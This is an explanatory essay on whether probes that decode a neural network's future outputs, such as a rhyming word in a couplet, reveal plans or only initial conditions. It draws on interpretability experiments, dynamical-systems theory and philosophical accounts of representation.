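# Decoded future actions in neural networks: representations or initial conditions?

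## What does it mean to decode a future action?

To decode a future action is to predict, from a neural network's internal activity, an output it has not yet produced. Suppose a language model receives the first line of a rhyming couplet, "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break, and then writes "and hoped that dawn would end the night." A simple classifier can often predict the rhyme from the model's internal activity at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. The couplet comes from *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), which reports tests of this kind on more than ten open models.

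Future actions can also be decoded in other systems. *NI-ACT* (2026) decoded the goal of a monkey's reach from premotor cortex before the cue to move. "Action" here covers a movement, a word, a final answer or a move in a game. It is well established that such predictions succeed, but much less clear what their success shows about the network.

### Layers, tokens and states

A neural network computes with long lists of numbers. Each number is an activation, the value of one internal unit on one input, and a layer is one stage of the computation. Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of 5,376 numbers in the case of Google's open model Gemma-3-27B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (62 in that model), and each layer adds something to them:

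h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

h_ℓ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ for the vectors after that layer's attention term is added. Attention copies information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Every layer adds to the running total, usually called the residual stream, and none overwrites it. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel.

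After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, often the most likely, appends it to the text and runs the model again. So the model produces "night" only after "and", "hoped" and the rest, and each of those words becomes input to later steps. At the line break, the model's only output is a set of probabilities for the next token.

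Recurrent networks, an older design that neuroscientists often use to model the brain, work differently. They carry a single vector forward through time:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

where x_t is the new input at step t. The vector h_t is the network's state: the full set of internal values which, with later inputs, fixes what the system does next. The rule F is its dynamics. The state from which a stretch of dynamics starts is the initial condition. Barez and colleagues' survey traces work on such states back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 followed a recurrent network's path from state to state as it took in a sentence word by word.

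A transformer also has a state, which includes the activations from every earlier token at every layer, because later tokens can draw on them through attention. A single vector, from one token and one layer, is only a small part of this state.

### Training and scoring a probe

The classifier in the couplet example is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. The most common kind is linear:

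ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

The vector h holds the activations, W is a table of learned weights with one row for each possible answer, and b is a list of offsets. For each answer, the probe multiplies every activation by the corresponding weight, adds up the results and adds the offset. It then picks the answer with the highest total. A linear probe can't combine activations in more complex ways, so it finds only information that is fairly easy to extract from the vector.

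Ma and Rui had a commercial model write 1,200 couplets, then removed the second lines and recorded each tested model's activations as it wrote its own. They labelled each example with the rhyming word that the tested model went on to produce, whether or not it rhymed well, so the probes were trained to predict the model's own later behaviour. They fitted the probes on 1,000 couplets and scored them on the other 200.

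Scoring a probe on held-out cases is essential because even a "small" probe can have many parameters. With one row for each of Gemma-3-27B's 262,208 tokens, W has about 1.4 billion entries, so it can fit 1,000 examples without learning a pattern that generalizes.

A quantity is decodable when a probe predicts it on new cases better than a stated baseline, which can be easy or hard to beat. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports probes that predict the upcoming moves of an agent built on the model GPT-OSS-20B. The best probe correctly predicted the next move 66% of the time and the next five moves in sequence 7.3% of the time. Random guessing among four moves would be right 25% and about 0.1% of the time. But an agent heading for a goal probably repeats some sequences often, so guessing only the most common ones would also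 beat random guessing.

Ma and Rui use a somewhat stronger baseline, based on how often each token occurs overall. On ordinary prose, their probes fell to the level of that baseline when predicting eight tokens ahead. The probes did far better at predicting the rhyming word, even though it also lies about eight tokens past the line break on average.

### Three possibilities

Suppose, then, that the rhyme is decodable at the line break. At least three accounts of the signal are open.

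On the representational reading, the signal stands for the future action, and the system uses it as such. For example, some part of the activations has the function of specifying "night", and later computation uses it for that purpose.

On the initial-condition reading, the signal is part of a starting state that leads to the action but doesn't represent it. Similarly, someone who knows exactly where a ball sits at the top of a slope can predict where it will come to rest, but nothing about the ball represents that place. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's outputs many steps ahead, even though the task requires only the current number and a rule for the next one.

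The signal may also be unused, meaning that a probe can read it but it has no effect on the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal odds, and let a network's scores for its two possible answers be 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the first answer always has the higher score and Z never changes the output. But a probe that reads the second score can recover Z without error.

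The representational and initial-condition readings can both be true of the same network. A signal that represents the rhyme still has to work by being part of the state from which the dynamics run, and much of the rest of that state may shape the second line without representing any word in it. The disagreement is about whether the signal represents the action as well as leading to it, which depends on what one takes representation to require.

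*ParaScopes* (2025) counts a model as planning at a given scale, such as a paragraph, if information about the content at that scale can be decoded before the model generates it. Under this definition, all three accounts above describe planning, even the one in which the model doesn't use the signal, so the definition doesn't distinguish between them. Hanna and Ameisen reject this usage and ask for evidence that the signal causes the later output.

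### Why a good score is weak evidence

The probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a vector preserves everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Their remedy is the control task. For the real task of labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, they made a control by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't reveal this memorisation, because they contain the same words.

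A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The two kinds of probe compared as follows on activations from ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task, and it learned meaningless labels nearly as well. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. A probe at the line break of a couplet could likewise detect the word "fright" and have learned from its training examples that "fright" tends to go with "night". The link between the two words would then be in the probe, and the activations it used would encode only the word the model had just read.

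A control has to account for the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a chain of written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. The paper's stricter control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes in the main analysis still beat it.

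*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks. Its prompt-based probe reached 74% on random labels, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that only the probe is responsible for success on random labels. A representation that makes each word easy to identify also contributes to that success.

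A probe's answer may also be guessable from the prompt. Sion (2026) notes in *Before the Choice* that a deterministic model's input constrains all its later activations, so a probe never reads anything that was in principle absent from the text. It is therefore more useful to compare the probe with a predictor that has the text but no access to the network. Sion trained a probe to identify a path that a model had not chosen in a small symbolic world. The probe scored 0.020, while a baseline that saw only the text and the model's choice scored 0.195.

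How much a probe adds to a text-only baseline depends on what it predicts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted with 98% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended, but a classifier using only the text reached 94 to 95%, mostly because questions mention years. The probe added about three points at best when predicting whether the model's answer would be correct. It beat a word-frequency baseline by 7.4 points when predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. Reading the activations helped most clearly on this last target, which is an action of the model's own.

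A baseline that uses the model's output probabilities is harder to beat than one that uses only its prompt. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict when language models are sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat a word-frequency baseline by 0.11. It beat a predictor based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, by only 0.033, and the 95% interval (−0.074 to +0.141) included zero.

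Even a probe that survives all this may be detecting something the network never uses. Activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing, as Barez and colleagues observe. They can also hold a different property that correlates with the target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that seems to find grammatical categories but may only be recognising words. In the couplet, attention at the line break may just copy the sound of "fright", and Ma and Rui concede that their probes would detect this whether or not anything later depended on it.

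### Changing the activations

Finding out whether a network uses a signal means interfering with it. Researchers have three standard ways of doing so.

Ablation removes something from the activations, by setting it to zero or to an average value, and checks whether the output changes. A probe can guide the removal. If w is the direction that a probe reads, the operation

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

deletes whatever the vector contains along w and leaves the rest alone. A changed output suggests that the deleted part mattered, provided the deletion did not damage anything else. An unchanged output settles less, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

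Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run. For example, one could save the model's vector at the line break after a line ending in "fear", insert it during a run on a line ending in "fright", and see which word the second line rhymes with.

Steering adds a direction v to the activations h while the network runs, h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction is often a difference between two averages, such as the mean activation for lines with one rhyme minus the mean for lines with another. Steering can show that adding a direction changes the output. It is weaker evidence of what the direction does when the network runs normally, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or affect the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

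An experiment by Hanna and Ameisen shows how readable a future action can be even when the model makes little use of that information. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a next sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe with one hidden layer, applied at the last token of the prompt before the model had written anything, could predict which of four common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer.

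They then patched that token at all layers at once, using activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and most of the time the original animal did not change. The probe had found a real regularity, but the model's choice of animal mostly did not depend on it. But the patch left the earlier tokens of the prompt unchanged, and Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features may determine the choice together, in which case changing only some of them would have little effect.

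## Why can a future output be decoded from a state that holds no plan?

If the model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on holds only the current number n in its state and adds 2 at every step, it will write n + 2t after t steps. A linear probe with a weight of 1 and an offset of 2t therefore predicts that number exactly for any t, even though the state has no entry for any later number. Hanna and Ameisen also mention a model that always writes the same token, whose future outputs are just as decodable without a plan. The same holds for a much larger class of systems, and the proof for linear ones takes a few lines.

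### The linear case

A linear system with no outside input follows two rules:

x(t+1) = W x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

The state x is a list of n numbers, the matrix W determines how x changes over time, and the matrix C turns x into an output y. Recurrent networks typically have a linear readout like C, as Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020) note in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, a review of dynamical-systems work in neuroscience. Their dynamics are usually nonlinear, a complication discussed below.

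Applying W once gives x(1) = W x(0). Applying it again gives x(2) = W² x(0), and after t steps x(t) = W^t x(0). The output is then

y(t) = C W^t x(0)

C W^t is a fixed matrix with one row for each output and one column for each activation, so it is a linear probe. A researcher who knows neither W nor C can find the probe's weights by regressing later outputs on starting states, as long as the examples include n linearly independent starting states. If y is a list of scores and the system takes the action with the highest score, the same probe recovers the scores and therefore the action.

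The counting model fits this form if its state includes a constant 1, because the addition can then be written as matrix multiplication. With the state (n, 1), the probe weights C W^t are (1, 2t).

The weights of a probe for an output fifty steps ahead include the effect of applying W fifty times. The system has not yet performed any of those fifty steps when the probe reads its state. Regression could learn these weights because the dynamics were the same in every training example.

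### Two units that rotate

Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues simulated a system of this kind in *Cortical Preparatory Activity* (2010), a paper mainly about recordings from monkeys. The system has two units, and its dynamics are

W = [1, −2π/360; 2π/360, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Each step turns the state counterclockwise by about 1 degree. They picked 25 starting states at random, held each one constant for a while as a rough analogue of preparing a movement, and then released the dynamics, which made both units oscillate.

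A single unit's behaviour looked unpredictable. The correlation between starting activity and average activity over a later interval was only 0.08, and the same starting activity could be followed by opposite patterns.

The arithmetic is easier with an exact rotation. (The matrix above also stretches the state slightly, by about 1.4% over 90 steps.) After t steps of exactly 1 degree, unit 1 has the value

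x₁(t) = cos(t°) x₁(0) − sin(t°) x₂(0)

So the probe weights for unit 1 are cos(t°) and −sin(t°). Here are two starts in which unit 1 has the same value:

| Steps | Probe weights (unit 1, unit 2) | Unit 1 from start (3, 1) | Unit 1 from start (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 30 | (0.87, −0.50) | 2.10 | 3.60 |
| 90 | (0, −1) | −1 | 2 |
| 180 | (−1, 0) | −3 | −3 |

After 90 steps, unit 1 equals minus the starting value of unit 2 and does not depend on its own starting value. The starting states (3, 1) and (3, −2) therefore lead to −1 and +2. Someone who recorded only unit 1 would find no relation between its activity at the start and at step 90, but a probe on the starting values of both units predicts unit 1's value at step 90 exactly.

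Probes can decode the outputs at step 91 and step 10,000 as exactly as the output at step 90. If accurate decoding were enough to establish a plan, the state's two numbers, which are just the coordinates of a point on a circle, would amount to plans for an endless series of outputs.

The simulation proves that a system can have decodable future outputs without any dedicated code for them, but not that a real system with decodable outputs lacks such a code. Churchland and colleagues argue that even if activity before a reach did represent the endpoint, some dynamics would still have to turn that representation into muscle activity, and they expect those dynamics to be fairly complex and nonlinear.

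### Observability

Control theory has long studied the reverse problem of whether one can work out the starting state from the outputs. Boyd (2012), in *Observability and state estimation*, stacks the matrices C, CW, CW², ..., CW^(T−1) into one tall matrix O, which maps a starting state to the next T outputs. Each block of rows in O is therefore a linear probe for the output at one future step.

*Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, defines a starting state as unobservable if it produces the same outputs as the zero state for every sequence of inputs. A system is observable if zero is its only unobservable state. A linear system is observable exactly when O has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. Looking at n steps is enough because higher powers of W are linear combinations of the lower ones.

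The oscillator shows both outcomes. Readings of unit 1 at steps 0 and 90 give x₁(0) and −x₂(0), and so the full starting state. Readings taken only every 180 steps are 3, −3, 3, −3 from both starts in the table, because the starting value of unit 2 does not affect them. Dahleh and colleagues work through the same case for an oscillating particle, whose velocity is unobservable if the interval between position measurements is a whole number of half-periods.

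Future outputs can be decoded from the full state of a linear system whether or not the system is observable. Observability distinguishes the parts of a state that affect some later output from the unobservable parts, which never do and are therefore unused signals in the strictest sense.

In *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin (2021) applied this idea to a model of motor cortex with 200 simulated neurons driving a two-jointed arm. They shifted the starting state by the same amount in different directions. Some shifts spoiled the movement, others changed the neurons' later activity in ways that cancelled out in the commands to the arm, and others died away. Only about eight directions had much effect on the movement, so many different starting states led to the same movement.

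They also chose the readout so that the starting states produced no command to the arm. In the notation above, C x(0) was zero while later outputs were not. A starting state can therefore produce no output itself and still determine what the system does next.

### Inputs and noise

Most systems also receive inputs u, and many are noisy. Adding both to the dynamics gives x(t+1) = W x(t) + B u(t) + w(t), where B is a matrix that feeds the inputs into the state and w is random noise. The output becomes

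y(t) = C W^t x(0) + Σ C W^(t−1−s) [B u(s) + w(s)]

with the sum running over the steps s from 0 to t−1. The first term is the old one. An engineer working out x(0) afterwards knows which inputs arrived and can subtract their effect, as Boyd does. A probe at time 0 has no such record and can allow for later inputs only to the extent that the starting state predicts them.

The current state sometimes predicts future inputs completely. If a linear system feeds its output back as input, so that u(t) = K y(t) for some matrix K, its dynamics matrix becomes W + BKC, and the original derivation applies with that matrix in place of W. A language model has similar but nonlinear feedback, because each token it writes becomes an input to the next step. If the software always picks the most likely token, no new information enters after the prompt, but if it samples from the model's probabilities, each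 draw acts as noise.

Noise makes decoding worse the further ahead the output is. Suppose a state is a single number that shrinks by a tenth at each step and then receives just enough fresh noise to keep its overall spread constant. The best possible probe explains 81% of the variance one step ahead, 35% at five steps, 12% at ten and 1.5% at twenty, although the state holds no plan. An ordinary system with some memory should therefore produce probe scores that start high and fade with distance. Ma and Rui found a steady fade on general text in all three models they tested this way.

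### Nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear system, the output after t steps is still a function of the starting state and the inputs. Glad (2014) writes this function in *Dynamic Systems* by nesting the next-state rule inside itself, once for each step, and applying the output function to the result. However, a linear probe is no longer guaranteed to be able to compute it.

In an extreme case, a state can determine every future output while a linear probe predicts the distant ones barely better than chance. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. The output is 1 if the state is at least one half and 0 otherwise. The binary digits of the starting state are then the current and future outputs in order. But a linear probe on a single number can only apply a cutoff. If starting states are spread evenly, the best cutoff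 for each output gets the current one right every time, the next one 75% of the time, the one after that 62.5%, and the output nine steps ahead 50.1%. A decoder that applied the doubling rule could recover every output from the same starting state.

Many nonlinear systems, however, are smooth, and a smooth system behaves almost linearly near any one state. Vyas and colleagues describe how researchers approximate a recurrent network with a set of linear systems, each accurate in its own region of the network's states. Within a region, the derivation above holds approximately.

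A second route to linearity is to add more quantities to the state. Suppose a system has two values, a and b, which follow

a(t+1) = p a(t)

b(t+1) = q b(t) + a(t)²

where p and q are constants. A linear probe on a and b can't compute the next b exactly, because that depends on the square of a. Now add a third unit that holds a². Its next value is p² times its current one, so the three values together form a linear system, and every later value of b is linearly decodable.

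The Koopman operator generalizes this trick. It takes any function of the state and returns a new function that gives the original function's value one step later. The operator is linear even when the dynamics are not, but *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2015) explains that it generally acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions. A network with thousands of activations can't hold infinitely many functions of its state, but it may hold enough for a linear probe to predict well some steps ahead, without any of them representing a future action.

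### What a probe can still tell us

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same final vector at the last token, so that single vector contains everything needed to recover the input. The distance between the two vectors depends smoothly on the model's parameters, so it is either zero for all parameter values or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them. The paper rules out the first possibility by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different vectors. Random initialization misses the thin set with probability one, and the paper proves that gradient descent never moves the model into it. Billions of comparisons in six trained models also found no two prompts with the same vector. The guarantee has exceptions, such as models whose numbers have been rounded to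 a coarse grid (quantization) or in which two tokens share the same starting vector.

If the last vector identifies the prompt, and the software always picks the most likely token, then the vector determines the whole continuation. In principle, a decoder could read the hundredth word from it before the model had written the first. But the obvious decoder would have to reconstruct the prompt and then run the whole language model on it. Reconstructing the prompt is already hard. The algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues provide needs the vectors from every position in the prompt, and they leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery in general as a problem with one correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

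This is a problem for any definition of planning as decodability. *ParaScopes* used limited decoders and found information equivalent to at least five tokens of upcoming text in small models. With no limit on the decoder, its definition would count every deterministic language model as planning everything it writes. So we learn almost nothing from the fact alone that a future action is decodable. We can learn more from how simple a decoder suffices, how far ahead it works, and how much better it does than a predictor that sees only the input.

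The decoder's simplicity matters because a weak decoder can't do much of the computation itself. If a linear probe can decode the answer to a long calculation that no linear function of the prompt could produce, the network has probably already done much of that calculation. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that probe scores also depend on the target's complexity, so scores for different targets are hard to compare. Yet two weights were enough to decode the future of the oscillator, which holds no plan.

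How far ahead an output can be decoded is informative mainly when accuracy doesn't fall with distance, and even then a plan isn't the only explanation. In the oscillator, for example, a probe that reads only unit 1 can't predict that unit's value 90 steps ahead but predicts it perfectly 180 steps ahead.

In one experiment, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, measured how far ahead probes could predict story events and compared the probes with predictors based on the input text. They had four open models write 500 stories each and used another model to mark the main events, 23,355 in all. Each event received one or more of three labels, for a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world. At the end of each event, linear probes on the activations predicted the labels of later events. The comparison predictors were fitted in the same way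 to text embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes from the story so far.

The probes beat a baseline of overall label frequencies for at least four events ahead in every model. For the next event, their lead in average precision (maximum 1) was between 0.19 and 0.28. Against the better of the two main text predictors, that lead shrank to between 0.04 and 0.09, and from the second event onward the probes no longer had a significant lead over both. Beating the label frequencies therefore doesn't show that the models plan four events ahead, since much of the signal at that range could come from features of the story that are apparent in the text, such as a recurring quarrel.

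The lead at the next event is better evidence that the models have computed something beyond what can easily be read from the embeddings. The size of the lead depends on the choice of embeddings, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. For three of the four models, an embedding of only the recent text did better than either main text predictor, though still worse than the activations. They also tried steering two of the models along the direction their probes used for social events. Gemma had the highest probe scores of the four, but steering did not control its stories as intended in a pilot with 30 stories per condition. OLMo, which had the largest lead over the text predictors, did write more or fewer social events as intended when the steering was stronger. This is weak support for preferring the comparison with text to the raw score, because only two models were steered and their leads were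 close (0.081 and 0.090).

Comparing a probe with a simple predictor that has only the text gives the right result for the counting model. Given "0, 2, 4", the predictor can extrapolate as well as any probe, so the probe has no advantage. The comparison would fail for a network that solves a difficult problem in its prompt to set the two starting values of an oscillator, then lets the oscillator run. A probe on those values would far outperform the simple predictor, even though the network holds no plan and produces all the later outputs by rotating a single point around a circle.

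## When does a signal count as representing an action?

A probe can predict the oscillator's output at step 90 exactly from the two numbers in the oscillator's starting state, but it seems odd to call those numbers a representation of that output. Philosophers disagree about what a signal needs, beyond being decodable, to represent a future action. They developed most of their answers for brains and for signals about the outside world. The couplet that rhymes "fright" with "night" can serve as a common test of these answers. Suppose a probe decodes "night" from a language model's activations at the line break.

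Harding (2023) notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that "representation" is often another name for an internal activation in machine learning. In that sense, the state at the line break is a representation by definition. Cognitive scientists usually use the word in a stronger sense, calling a state a representation when they want to explain what a system does by what the state stands for.

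### Information

The simplest account holds that a signal represents whatever it carries information about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value. H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. Suppose a model ends its second lines equally often on "night", "light", "sight" and "bright", so the entropy of the last word is 2 bits. If the state at the line break always narrows the choice to two equally likely words, 1 bit remains, so the state carries 1 bit of information about the last word.

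*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that this account explains why a probe would be evidence of representation. But the account counts far too many things as represented. The state at the line break also carries information about "fright", the mood of the poem and probably the length of the second line, so it would represent all of these. The oscillator's starting state would represent every output it will produce. And because mutual information is symmetric, the word would also represent the state.

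Another problem is that representations can be wrong. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a signal carries the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were the same as carrying information in this sense, the state could represent that the line will end in "night" only when the line does end that way, so a failed plan would be impossible.

### A user and a function

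Most theorists therefore also require that something use the signal. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, describes representation as a relation between a signal, what it stands for, and a process that uses the signal to act on or think about that thing. In the couplet, that process would be whatever later computation selects the rhyming word. If that computation uses the activations at "fright" but not those at the line break, the probe has found a signal at the line break that nothing uses.

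The user also makes error possible, because a signal can fail to carry the information it has the function of carrying. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, defines a thing's function, roughly, as what things of its type have done that explains why the type keeps being reproduced. A type may perform its function only rarely. The eyeblink reflex, for example, often fires when nothing is about to enter the eye. Bechtel further concludes that a representation need not correlate with what it represents. For example, a radiation alarm that has given only false alarms still represents leaks.

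Training can play a part in shaping language models similar to the one evolution plays in shaping organisms. The philosopher Nicholas Shea's 2018 account of representation allows for this. As Harding summarises it, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information about the property and this information helps explain how the system performs a task function. A task function is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. If rhyming is such a behaviour, the state at the line break represents "night" provided that its correlation with "night" helps explain how the model rhymes.

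Shea's account also gives a sensible result for the model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6. The model's state correlates perfectly with the current number and with the number fifty steps later, but only the correlation with the current number helps explain how the model gets each next number right. So the state represents the current number and no later one. The account is harder to apply to real language models, because developers first train them to predict text and then tune them with a different objective. Harding notes that this makes it harder to say which process fixes a model's task functions.

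### Instructions and forecasts

A signal about a future action differs from philosophers' usual examples, such as the fly detector in a frog's eye, which responds to a fly that is already there. The state at the line break comes before the word and may help cause it.

Millikan explains the difference between directive and descriptive representations with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. The list is directive if a shopper uses it to decide what to buy, so if the bag doesn't match the list, the mistake is in what the shopper bought. The same list is descriptive if someone uses it as an inventory of the bag, and then a mismatch is a mistake in the list. A directive representation has the function of guiding whatever uses it to produce a certain result, even if that result never occurs. For example, a person can want to square the circle even though it is impossible.

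Suppose the state at the line break specifies "night" but the model ends the line on "pain". The state was false if it was a forecast, but if it was an instruction, nothing was wrong with it and the model failed to carry it out. Ma and Rui labelled each couplet with the word that the model went on to write, so a probe that correctly read "night" from the state would be marked wrong. A probe could therefore score lower on a model that often failed to carry out its plans than on an oscillator, which has no plans.

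However, if researchers can blame every mismatch on execution, no outcome will count against the claim that the state specified "night". Millikan's theory limits this excuse, because a function requires a history of success. Signals of this type must have led to the words they specify often enough to explain why training kept them.

Some signals both describe and direct. A hen's food call tells her chicks that there is food and gets them to come and eat it. Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal, and suggests that human intentions are probably among them. An intention directs what a person does and also describes their future, so that they can plan around it. Motor commands can work the same way. Before someone holds out an arm, muscles in the legs and trunk tense to keep the body balanced, because the command to the arm is a reliable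 sign that it will soon be up.

The state at the line break could also play both roles. It could cause the model to write "night", which is forward planning. It could also influence the choice of the words before "night", "dawn would end the", which is backward planning. In backward planning, other parts of the computation rely on "night" coming later, much as the leg muscles rely on the arm going up.

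Artiga (2014) objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that function-based theories which accept these double signals imply that every representation is one. Any descriptive signal prompts a range of behaviours in its user, so it also seems to direct the user to perform one of them. A fair reply is that the instruction "do one of these many things" rarely explains how a system works, whereas "end on 'night'" might.

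### Representations and triggers

Researchers can easily attribute directive content too freely. In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey posed what he called the job description challenge, which is to explain what a state does in a system that makes it function as a representation. His main target was the idea that a state represents whatever reliably triggers it. The immune system reliably reacts to infections, but we don't say that its job is to represent them. In a later paper, which Yetman quotes, Ramsey complained that researchers were counting every causal link between a network's input and output as a representation.

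*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) extends the challenge to states that shape what a system does. A doorstop stops a door, but it doesn't represent the instruction "stop moving here". Likewise, if saying that a state represents "night" means only that it causes "night", we may as well use the word "causes".

Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. The contribution is specific if, roughly, a slightly different state would produce a slightly different outcome. A motor neuron in the spinal cord can make its muscle contract only by firing, so Ward calls its firing a trigger rather than a representation. A state of premotor cortex that can lead to grasping with different fingers, or from different hand positions, represents grasping.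 It needs only the capacity to produce the outcome through different behaviours, so it qualifies even if no obstacle ever forces a change in behaviour.

By this standard, the state at the line break must be able to lead to "night" through different second lines. If a researcher forced the second line to begin with "but" instead of "and", the model would have to produce different words that still ended in "night". If the state only set off one fixed sequence of eight words, it would be a trigger rather than a representation.

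Ward's proposal needs a limit on what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can beat at 80 or 90 beats per minute, and if those count as different behaviours, the proposal implies that the heart represents the circulation of blood. Ward suggests that either the explanatory context or the system that uses the signal could set the limit, but acknowledges difficulties with both. The problem is just as bad for text, because replacing "hoped" with "wished" already produces a different line.

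### The Watt governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that some systems are better understood through their dynamics, without reference to representation. His example was James Watt's centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine at a constant speed. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

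If the engine turns at speed ω, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle follows

θ″ = n²ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

where θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes, θ″ is its acceleration, n is the gear ratio between flywheel and spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction. The angle sets the valve, which in turn changes ω. An engineer can work out the governor's behaviour from this equation and a similar one for the engine, and neither equation mentions representation.

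The arm angle still seems to stand for the engine's speed. Van Gelder objected that people never describe the angle this way in standard explanations of the governor. Bechtel replies that they do in effect, because they explain the valve's movement by how the arms register the speed. Watt needed the arms because the flywheel's speed could not move the valve directly.

Van Gelder also argued that the angle doesn't correlate properly with the speed, since the arms are always catching up. The equation partly supports him, because the angle fixes the speed only when the arms are steady, through cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). For Bechtel, the lag only makes the signal slightly wrong sometimes, which any theory of representation has to allow. Van Gelder's deepest objection was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle for the concept of representation. Bechtel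 sees no reason why a signal can't stand for something that it also helps to change.

Bechtel's replies are convincing about the engine's present speed, but they don't extend to its future speed. Under a steady load, someone who knew the engine's speed, the arm angle and the angle's rate of change could predict the speed ten seconds later. The future speed can therefore be decoded from the machine's state, but it is only a consequence of that state, and no part of the machine uses the arm angle as a stand-in for it. According to Ward, the angle isn't an instruction to the valve either, because it can move the valve in only one way, through the linkage.

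Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that some problems are "representation-hungry". The governor's arms are in constant contact with the engine, but in long-range planning, Bechtel explains, the things that matter are absent, so the system needs something inside it to stand in for them. Absence alone doesn't create this need. The oscillator's output at step 90 is as absent as a word the model hasn't written yet, and the oscillator produces it just by rotating. Clark and Toribio's argument is stronger when earlier behaviour has to suit the absent thing, as when a model chooses "dawn would end the" to prepare for "night".

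### Criteria for language models

Harding turned the philosophical conditions into criteria that researchers can test on a language model. The model is split at some layer and position. The upstream part turns an input s into a vector of activations h(s), and the downstream part turns that vector into an output. Over the set of inputs that make up a task, the pattern of activations represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

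- **Information:** the pattern bears information about Z.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to misrepresent Z for some input.

Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim they are necessary and sufficient. They concern properties of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. In "John danced waltzes across the room", "waltzes" is a noun regardless of what the model does, so a state that leads the model to treat it as a verb is wrong.

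A future output is not independent in this way, because the state helps to produce it. The oscillator passes the first criterion, because its starting state carries information about unit 1's value at step 90. It seems to pass the second as well, because changing the starting state changes that value. The misrepresentation criterion ought to rule the oscillator out, but it is hard to say what would count as misrepresenting one's own future output. If a researcher edits the state at the line break from "night" to "light" and the model then writes "light", the edited state matches the output.

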